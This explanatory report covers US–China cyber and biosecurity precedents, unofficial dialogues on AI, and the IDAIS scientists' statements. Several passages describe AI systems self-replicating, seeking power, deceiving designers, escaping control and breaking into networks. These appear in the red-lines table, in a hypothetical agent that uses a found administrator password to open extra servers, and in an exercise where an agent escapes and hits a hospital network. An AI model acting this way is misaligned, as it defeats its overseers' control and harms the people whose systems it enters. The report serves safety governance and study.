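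The improvement did not last. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes a session of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue that November, at which the Americans warned of "backsliding". Chinese hackers were pursuing technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. Segal heard no Chinese reply. The Chinese delegates also refused to discuss military cyber operations and referred the Americans to China's official documents, which did not address their questions.

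In spring 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative said that China had violated the agreement. Its report helped justify new tariffs, so the office had a reason to present the evidence strongly. That July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

The most routine part of the agreement, an email address for reporting incidents, worked for a while. The two governments took almost nine months to set it up, and some observers mocked them for it. Chinese participants said the governments had used it for more than 2,000 incidents by January 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Most of these involved counterfeit sites, website weaknesses and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.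 The governments could deal with them without either admitting to spying.

### The Tianjin guidelines

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members had discussed codes of conduct for scientists for nearly two decades, because a biologist who recognises how someone could misuse research may be able to stop them. China proposed a model code in 2015, according to Tianjin University. The university's biosafety centre then drafted a version that China and Pakistan submitted to the convention's review conference in 2016.

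This draft began as a Chinese and Pakistani proposal. From January 2021 the Tianjin centre revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies. They worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, according to the IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. They also held two workshops with scientists from universities and industry, and took comments from more than 20 countries.

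The result was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a set of ten voluntary principles. They cover ethics, the law, responsible research, the treatment of research participants, risk management, training, the publication of findings, public engagement, the duties of institutions and international cooperation. A university or company can use them to write its own code or improve an existing one, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* explains.

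The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies, endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. The signatories of its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) include Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. The US and Chinese governments were by then quarrelling over the origins of COVID-19, but the academies could still cooperate on biology, at least through an international body and on a text that did not require agreement about how the pandemic began.

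Diplomats had more trouble keeping the guidelines out of that quarrel. In September 2021 China sent them to the UN Secretary-General in a letter that credited both universities (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). A senior Chinese diplomat also presented them at a Geneva meeting held under the convention. The South China Morning Post described the effort behind them as "led by China and Pakistan" and reported the announcement in the context of the dispute over the pandemic. Beijing had an obvious interest then in appearing responsible about biological risks, which could make an American official wary of promoting a text named after a Chinese city.

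In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the academies also asked the convention's members to adopt the text. Endorsement would make the principles better known but would not create a way to check whether laboratories followed them.

### Companies, proof and non-state actors

The role of private companies complicated the cyber talks from the start. Chinese delegates distrusted Microsoft as well as the US government, and recalled a 2008 software upgrade that had turned many Chinese screens dark. American companies were the main victims of commercial theft, and one of them produced the main evidence on compliance. But the 2015 commitment covered only what governments did or knowingly supported, so a government could keep its promise while some of the theft continued. FireEye thought the groups it tracked included contractors,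 criminals and patriotic volunteers as well as soldiers, with varying degrees of state direction.

Harvard's Belfer Center brought technology companies from both countries into a separate Track II dialogue on cyber conflict, and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines drew on consultations with scientists from industry. An agreement on AI would depend even more on companies.

Chinese participants doubted that attribution, or tracing a cyberattack to its source, could be done reliably. Some American experts told RAND that this was a talking point, because many Chinese intrusions were careless and easy to trace. RAND's interviewees suggested a standing group to examine accusations jointly, and in January 2017 Chinese delegates showed some interest in having a neutral third party judge the evidence.

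Even knowing exactly who carried out a theft would not have shown whether it was meant to help a company. In 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, called the 2015 agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither country trusted the other to judge intent. He warned that the same problem could affect agreements on frontier AI. The Tianjin guidelines avoided such disputes by recommending good practice without making accusations, but this also makes it difficult to show that they have changed any laboratory's behaviour.

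Both countries were more willing to cooperate against people who worked for neither government. RAND listed spam, child pornography, ordinary cybercrime and terrorist recruitment as possible places to start, and the reporting channel dealt mainly with such problems. Kimmel found a similar preference when he asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for official talks on AI. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the risks from non-state actors had some of the highest combined scores for feasibility and value. But the seven former officials, who had taken part in government talks with China, were more pessimistic than the six people from unofficial AI dialogues. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks.

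## How unofficial US–China talks on AI are set up and run

Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review also reports a dozen since 2023, but includes Track 1.5 meetings. Both figures cover the West as a whole, so the number of purely US–China dialogues is probably lower. The count is also a poor guide to how often people meet, because a series that has run for seven years may count only once.

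### The main channels

| Channel | When and where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Since 2019, in third countries and online | Experts on AI and national security | Limits on military and security uses |
| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy | Eighth round in Beijing, October 2025 | Former officials, scholars, business people | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G |
| Thailand meeting | May 2024 | American and Chinese specialists | AI |
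| Carnegie Endowment | Active in 2026 | American and Chinese AI experts | AI |
| CSIS | Active in 2026 | Includes economists and China specialists | Economics, including AI |
| Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department (Track 1.5) | Beijing, August 2026 | About 40 people, with officials on the Chinese side | Trade, AI and other subjects |
| IDAIS | Since 2023 | Chinese and Western AI scientists | Catastrophic risks |

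The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the longest-running US–China channel in the table. Its Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to Brookings (2025), the two teams have stayed largely the same and moved their meetings online during the pandemic. They found early on that they shared no definitions for basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary together and published it in August 2024. In mid-2026, Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, presented the dialogue's work together at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

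In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass, who also takes part on the American side, describes the dialogue's progress as "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks suddenly become more productive. This makes it hard for a funder to tell whether a dialogue is moving slowly or has failed.

Scott Singer of Carnegie convenes the dialogues. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, attended several "very substantive" discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.

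### Purpose, place and money

An organiser first has to decide what the meeting is for. Sometimes officials want a low-stakes way to try out an idea. In one case, China had cut off military talks after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the Americans used Track II meetings to suggest at what level and on what topics the talks might resume, then negotiated through formal channels.

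The scientific dialogues that Guest and colleagues recommend work more slowly. Their participants try to reach a shared view of a danger and then persuade their own institutions to accept it. Guest and colleagues advise keeping the scope narrow, because a meeting that covered every possible harm from AI could only treat each one superficially.

Even a narrow meeting can backfire, because arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe means arguing that it will be very powerful, which may make some listeners want to build it faster. Guest and colleagues say they have seen this reaction repeatedly among researchers and policy people, though they offer only anecdotes. They advise facilitators to keep bringing the discussion back to safety.

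Both sides also need to agree on the purpose before they travel. Hass calls the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result. An unofficial meeting can fail in the same way, and its organisers have no ministry to prepare it.

Guest and colleagues suggest a neutral venue, such as Singapore or Switzerland, with good flights and manageable visa rules, and a schedule that leaves time for shared meals and excursions. Visa rules can affect who is able to attend, so a meeting in an American city may lose the Chinese participants it most needs. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), participants asked the United States to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars in semiconductors and AI.

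Inviting people from other countries can make a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China. But it can also make the meeting look biased toward the United States, because of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. Including more countries also makes agreement harder, but Guest and colleagues think it is usually worth the trouble.

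They advise organisers to take money only from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy on the other country. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because Cyrus Eaton paid for so much of it.

### The dispute over who attends

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people with different opinions of the other country. A delegation made up only of doves would have trouble convincing more hawkish people at home.

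Critics complain that foreign policy and military experts outnumber AI engineers at these meetings. An article in China-US Focus argues for more cooperation between scientists and the private sector, and Kimmel points out that much of the expertise is in AI companies, universities and safety organisations.

The delegation lists from the 2025 digital economy dialogue partly support the critics. They name 16 Chinese and eight American participants. A few of the Chinese participants worked in technical fields, including the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, whose other members came mostly from finance, insurance, consulting and policy organisations. Neither list shows anyone affiliated with a company that trains frontier models. But most participants were business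 people and academics, which is reasonable for a dialogue about the digital economy. The participants themselves recommended including AI companies in future talks.

The right mix of participants depends on the subject. Brookings and Tsinghua discuss military uses of AI, so they need people who understand how armed forces behave in a crisis. A group that wants to agree on how to test AI models needs people with experience testing them.

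Engineers from the leading companies know the most about current dangers, but they could also give away the most. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider leaving out researchers who are advancing the most capable systems, unless their presence would be especially valuable. This advice conflicts with the demand for more engineers. Organisers could instead invite people who evaluate models or respond to security incidents, since they may know enough about the dangers without knowing how to build the next system.

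Organisers must also decide how many people to replace each time. Bringing in new participants involves more people in the talks, but returning participants already trust each other and know the rules. Two of the channels in the table share at least one participant, Xiao Qian, who attended both the digital economy dialogue and the dialogue with Brookings.

Trust can also suffer if participants overestimate each other's influence. A scientist might support a safety measure in good faith, but their employer might then do the opposite. Guest and colleagues recommend making clear from the start how little any one person may be able to change. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, which may limit what those participants can say and affects how others should interpret it.

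### Choosing an agenda

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what the two countries had already written. For *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, they analysed more than 40 government and corporate documents in the original languages. They used an adapted version of AGORA, an archive that classifies AI governance documents by the risks and measures they cover, and compared both the risks that each country recognised and its approach to governing them. They found strong or moderate overlap on:

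- making algorithms transparent
- making systems reliable
- involving many kinds of stakeholder in governance
- using AI itself to improve safety

Kimmel took some of the topics in the expert poll from this study. The poll's highest-rated topics, such as chemical and biological threats, were more specific and more alarming than the overlaps in the documents, partly because the two methods measure different things. Two governments can endorse reliable AI in public documents without being ready to share information about it, while an experienced negotiator may see room for a deal on something those documents hardly mention. The documents are a good source of uncontroversial opening topics, but organisers should ask people who have negotiated with the other side before building a meeting around one of them.

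During the meeting, technical questions tend to divide people less than political ones, because both sides can more often check the answers. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to supply relevant research and to point out when participants are talking past each other. They cite a case from Peter Jones's work in which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to make the first move. The deadlock ended when Jones pointed out that both sides were making the same assumption.

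If the full group gets stuck, a smaller one may make progress. Jones suggests, for example, that Indian and Pakistani submariners might find a way forward that their wider delegations could not, because they share the experience of working on submarines.

### Discussing AI without leaking know-how

Some topics are risky because of what participants might reveal. Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

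They call the first "proliferation", meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Safety research can spread this knowledge by accident. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful. If an American researcher explains the technique in detail, a Chinese developer may get a model that is both safer and more useful, and the same is true in reverse.

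The second danger is that a participant reveals how capable their country's systems already are, against their government's wishes. They might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while describing where a company is investing. A rival could then attack a weakness, prepare for a strength, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

Guest and Williams are less sure whether such disclosures would speed up an AI race. In one formal model, more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In a later model, this happens only when a small lead in performance greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

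Their basic rule is to choose topics that people can discuss using public information. The table lists some of their suggestions and the leaks that could still occur.

| Safer topic | Why it is safer | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices, such as outside testing before release | People can compare procedures without describing a model's design | A new test for some danger may suggest that a company's models now pose it |
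| National regulation | Participants can compare public rules | Views on the most urgent risks may draw on unreleased models |
| International institutions and red lines | Most questions concern rules and organisations | Stressing one risk may hint at progress in that area |
| Keeping dangerous systems from third parties | Some measures, such as norms on publishing research, still work when everyone knows them | Details of how a company guards its models could help a thief |
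| How accidents or misuse might happen | Participants can use published research | Examples may come from unreleased systems |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | The work need not make any single system more capable | Methods may depend on details of particular systems |

The last topic is a good candidate for joint work because one country may not be able to solve it alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading algorithms caused harm in financial markets. AI systems from different countries could likewise interact to cause an accident that neither developer would have found by testing its own system.

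A drawback of these rules is that participants who discuss only published research may miss the newest dangers, which companies often see first in unreleased models. Guest and Williams do not try to settle how much safety benefit would justify a leak. They also do not cover espionage against participants, which could happen even if everyone followed the rules during the sessions.

Guest and colleagues think that dialogues probably add little to the spread of know-how, since researchers who want to share an idea can publish it or present it at a conference. This argument is persuasive for academic work but less so for trade secrets, which companies take care not to publish. Organisers can reduce the risk of leaks by setting written limits on technical detail and choosing participants likely to respect them.

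### Confidentiality, joint texts and briefings

Guest and colleagues recommend holding talks under the Chatham House Rule, which means participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. People can then speak more freely, and a useful proposal does not become controversial because of who made it.

Keeping participants' names secret is harder to justify. It may protect someone from attack at home, but it also makes the meeting less credible, and Guest and colleagues doubt that organisers could or should hide the names from governments. They suggest publishing some of them. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists wrote safety guidelines for genetic engineering, went further and invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this made the recommendations more legitimate. But most of the scientists at Asilomar came from the United States and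 allied countries, so they ran less risk of looking disloyal.

A joint text can show each country that experts in the other share its worries, which might weaken the argument that precautions are pointless because the other side won't take any. But participants may become more guarded if they know they have to agree on a text to publish. Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't need to reach a public consensus.

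The digital economy dialogue chose to publish its 2025 text. In it, the group urged the two governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres, and to start talks on compatible ways of testing models. It also proposed that leading AI companies and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control. These ideas are fairly specific, but the same text covers rare earths, export licences, 6G and Chinese batteries for American data centres, so an official who opposes easier chip exports could dismiss the whole document. A shorter text on one subject would be easier to defend, and a private memo could include points the participants disagreed on.

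Finding the right officials is also difficult. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* lists the delegations at the official 2024 talks. China's Foreign Ministry led a group that included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs commission. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Asia Society finds that responsibility for frontier AI is divided in both countries, so participants who brief only the diplomats may miss the agency that would have to carry out their idea.

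Officials may also resent the approach. Guest and colleagues note that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared political attacks for associating with supposed communist stooges. They advise participants to say plainly that they represent only themselves and to avoid discussing wider relations between the countries. Kimmel thinks governments should do more, by publicly asking outside experts for advice and paying closer attention to the unofficial talks.

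Finally, organisers have to keep the series going. Political crises have often stopped official US–China talks, and the digital economy group wants contacts that can survive a change of government. CISS suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Organisers have an interest in believing this, and they should still ask whether their last proposals had any effect. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that Track II can gain time and prepare for official talks, but needs some support from both governments to work.

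### An illustrative meeting on incident notification

In a hypothetical example, an American university and a Chinese research institute want to hold a two-day meeting on AI incident notification, or how one country would warn the other about a dangerous failure. They could start with the recent case of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which disclosed a cyberattack involving an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face's chief executive later wondered what would have happened if his company had kept quiet.

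Four months before the meeting, the hosts invite eight people from each country to Singapore. Half are engineers who have tested models or handled security incidents, and the rest are former officials and specialists in crisis communication. A foundation without party ties funds the meeting. In the invitation, the hosts pose one question: if an AI agent being tested in one country breaks into computers in the other, what should the country running the test tell the other, and how soon? Both teams approve the agenda and a short bilingual list of terms before participants book their flights.

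On the first morning, participants go through published incidents and work out when each affected party learned of the problem. In the afternoon, they do an exercise in which a fictional laboratory loses control of an agent, a hospital network abroad slows down six hours later, and the laboratory traces the cause after 20 hours. Each team writes down what it would send and want to receive at both points. The organisers fix the agent's abilities in advance, so nobody needs to draw on knowledge of an unreleased model.

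Suppose the teams disagree about how much to reveal. The side under attack wants to know how the agent escaped, but the other side fears exposing a weakness in its own security. On the second day, four engineers draft a first notice containing only what a network operator needs: the time, the kinds of computer affected, how to recognise the agent, whether it is still running, and whom to contact. They leave out the model's design and how the agent escaped.

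The former officials in these talks discuss who would answer a call in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The group therefore proposes that technical staff exchange test messages every month, so that the channel is already in use when something serious happens. The reporting address set up after the 2015 cyber agreement is an encouraging precedent.

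The meeting ends with a one-page draft notice and a list of disagreements, including whether a company or a government should send the warning. Participants may share both documents with officials but may not reveal who said what. Within two weeks the Americans brief the State and Commerce Departments and the National Security Council, while the Chinese brief the Foreign Ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Each team asks whether any of these agencies would accept a test message. If one agency in each country agrees, the next meeting, six months later, starts with the test results. If none does, the participants ask why and test the notice between their own institutions.

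## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their statements

The scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have met five times since October 2023 and have published a consensus statement each time, even though agreeing on a public text can make people less candid. Participants sign as individuals, and the statements do not bind any government.

### Founders, money and procedure

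Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, has signed several later statements.

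The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American research group, and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Heide is also a co-author of Guest and colleagues' guide to AI dialogues.

The forum's known funders are foundations, as that guide advised. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $1,167,513, which Open Philanthropy recommended as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to its own account of the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. However, its partners in China include two organizations that develop AI models, the Beijing Academy of Artificial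 Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Meeting | Date | Local partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks in general |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
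| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists usually finish their text before they present it to officials. In Beijing they held discussions and worked on the statement on the first day. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice they worked on the statement during the first half of the meeting, and policy experts joined for the second, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*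 (2026) reports that the London participants drafted and signed their text within three days. Some of these texts are long and technical, so the organisers probably arrive with a draft.

This order of work makes it harder for officials to bargain over the wording. But the meetings are not purely Track II. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* reported that Chinese officials took part in the Beijing meeting. A senior manager at Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement.

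### Oxford and Beijing

The first statement came out on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces it in full. The signatories thought AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to:

- register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
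- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents
- require independent audits of developers' security and of their models' safety

They asked developers to give the authorities their risk assessments and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked public agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Researchers would have to find ways to make systems follow their designers' intentions and withstand attack.

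The scientists also wanted "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The scientists did not say what the red lines were or explain how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, which other people may have downloaded onto their own machines.

Five months later in Beijing, the scientists named five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table adds a possible test for each.

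| Red line | What the scientists would prohibit | A possible test | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or build one of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | Put the system in a closed network with spare computers and see whether it installs a working copy of itself | How much access the testers should give it |
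| Power seeking | Actions by a system to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Compare the access it acquired with the access its operator authorised | How much power is too much |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Compare people who use the system with people who have only the internet | How large an increase is "substantial" |
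| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Let it attack a replica of a real company's network | How to convert a break-in on a replica into financial loss |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Reward the system for hiding an ability that its testers know it has | How to detect deception that succeeds |

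Developers would have to use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross these lines. States would register models and large training runs and adopt matching rules. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety and encouraged exchanges of visiting researchers.

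### What would count as crossing a line

Power seeking is the hardest of the five to test. Suppose a company gives an AI agent one server and asks it to check a website for faults. The logs show that the agent found an administrator's password, used it to open three more servers and finished early. The agent increased its power, but the logs alone can't show that it did so "unduly". That depends on whether the operator had forbidden the extra access, whether the task needed it and whether the agent gave it up afterwards. An agent that earns money for its owner by trading shares also gains control of more resources, but this isn't undue because the owner assigned it that task.

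Somebody must decide how much power an AI system should have before anyone can tell by observation whether it has "unduly" gained more. A regulator could replace "unduly" with a list of what the system may obtain. An agent would cross the line if it obtained passwords, money or computing power that were not on the list and kept them after its operator told it to stop. An auditor could check this from records, but the rule would miss influence that a system gains by permitted means, for example by advising thousands of officials who come to rely on it.

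The difficulty appeared when researchers turned red lines into measurements. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework, which is described in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). An accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 large models against the framework's red lines and early-warning indicators. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, which correspond roughly to four of the Beijing lines. It also has categories for persuasion and for collusion between systems, but none for power seeking.

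The other lines also have problems. The rule on self-improvement requires human approval *and* assistance. If a company told a system to train its own successor but gave it no assistance, the system would have crossed the line on a literal reading. Testers can only catch attempts at deception that fail, so a system that consistently misled them would look safe.

The Beijing scientists also mixed prohibitions on a system's abilities with prohibitions on its actions. Testers can look for an ability before a company releases a model, whereas an action may show up only in use. But prohibiting a dangerous ability may force developers to give up a useful one, because a system that can find and repair flaws in software can usually exploit them too. Russell thinks red lines should change how companies build systems. According to Mashable, he complained that companies now try to reduce unacceptable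 behaviour only after they have built a system.

A separate appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines. Of the five red lines in the Beijing statement, those on cyberattacks and weapons come closest to this standard, because testers can already measure the relevant skills and governments would only have to choose a threshold.

### Venice and Shanghai

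In Venice the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

**Emergency preparedness.** Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registering models, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed the statement, explained why this is needed in a New York Times article, which Portside reprinted as *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*. She asked "who are you going to call?" if researchers found in six months that models were starting to improve themselves.

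In their safety assurance framework, the scientists introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and a system would shut down automatically if someone used it outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

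**Independent verification research.** Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund research into ways of checking developers' claims without exposing their secrets. Possible methods included audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. States might eventually use these methods to check each other. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had allowed rival states to reach agreements before, such as those on nuclear arms control.

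Two published versions of the text differ on research funding. In the version printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), the research funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. IDAIS's statement has "a significant fraction" instead. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so he was probably working from a genuine draft. The difference suggests that the one-third target was in dispute.

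Futurism complained that the Venice statement was fairly vague about the risks and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, but the scientists had named specific dangers in Beijing and referred back to them.

In Shanghai they focused on one of those dangers, that AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. Yao told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Computer scientists can often prove what a conventional algorithm will do, but nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model.

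The scientists made three requests:

- Developers should test advanced models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards.
- States should agree on verifiable red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards.
- Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections later.

Much of this repeated earlier statements. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the text, thought the main novelty was its urgency. The signatories had previously placed these dangers mostly in the future, but now they wrote that some existing systems had shown both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, and gave examples. An experiment can establish that a system is capable of this, but propensity is harder to establish because it depends on how often the system behaves that way in ordinary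 use.

### London

In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and issued a statement on the risk of non-state actors misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions define non-state actors slightly differently. The signatories asked states, particularly the United States and China, to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological capabilities as a common threat.

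On cyberattacks, the scientists proposed that governments protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and build their own capacity to test models. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that require testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The scientists wanted a legal compact for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses first, and would check the identity of people using the most dangerous models. Countries would also share warnings of attacks. In the longer term, public money would help replace old systems and rewrite software in programming languages that rule out common errors.

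In their biological proposals, the scientists distinguished between models that a company keeps on its own servers and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can train a model it hosts to refuse dangerous requests, check who is using it and watch for misuse. It loses most of that control over an open-weight model, so they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They described this as a way to slow the spread of such knowledge, not a lasting solution. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for graded oversight of models, similar to the safety levels that biology laboratories use.

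The evidence on biology was already strong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. These tasks are not the same as making a weapon, and the London signatories themselves wrote that, as of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work.

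### The London forecast in December 2026

The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within the next year, or by about April 2027. This would require AI systems that have the necessary abilities and that people with few resources can use.

The evidence for the abilities is good. AISI found that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years of experience. CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence, and that the timeline was "not years, it is months". American agencies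 were not relying only on public information, because they had early access to Anthropic's newest models, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. The warning was still a forecast, so it supports the scientists' judgement but does not confirm it.

Access is less clear. According to Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected institutions, then opened it to the public after adding safeguards. Shortly before the agencies' warning, the US government barred foreign nationals from two later Anthropic models. These measures resemble what the scientists had recommended, but they cover only one company. In USSC's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, Australian technology analyst Olivia Shen pointed out that China or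 other states and companies could be developing equally advanced models. If one of them released such a model with open weights, access controls elsewhere would do little good.

As of December 2026, the forecast therefore looks plausible but unproven, with about four months left to run. The attack on Hugging Face that involved an OpenAI agent showed that such systems can break into real companies, but not that an unskilled criminal could direct one to do so. The forecast would be clearly confirmed if investigators traced the shutdown of a hospital network or power grid to a few people without specialist skills who had relied on an AI model. A rise in AI-assisted fraud would not be enough, since criminals could already commit fraud without help from a state.

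The phrase "certain state-level capabilities" is vague enough that the signatories could claim their forecast was right if amateurs gained just one technique that only intelligence services had used before, even if those amateurs could not carry out a whole operation. The forecast could also prove wrong because governments and companies took the warning seriously and restricted access in time.

### What changed between Oxford and London

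The scientists' demands became more specific. In Oxford they asked for red lines without naming any, in Beijing they named five, and in Venice they described how a developer might show that a model was safely below them. By the London meeting they were recommending defences, such as DNA screening and safer programming languages, that an official could assign to a particular agency.

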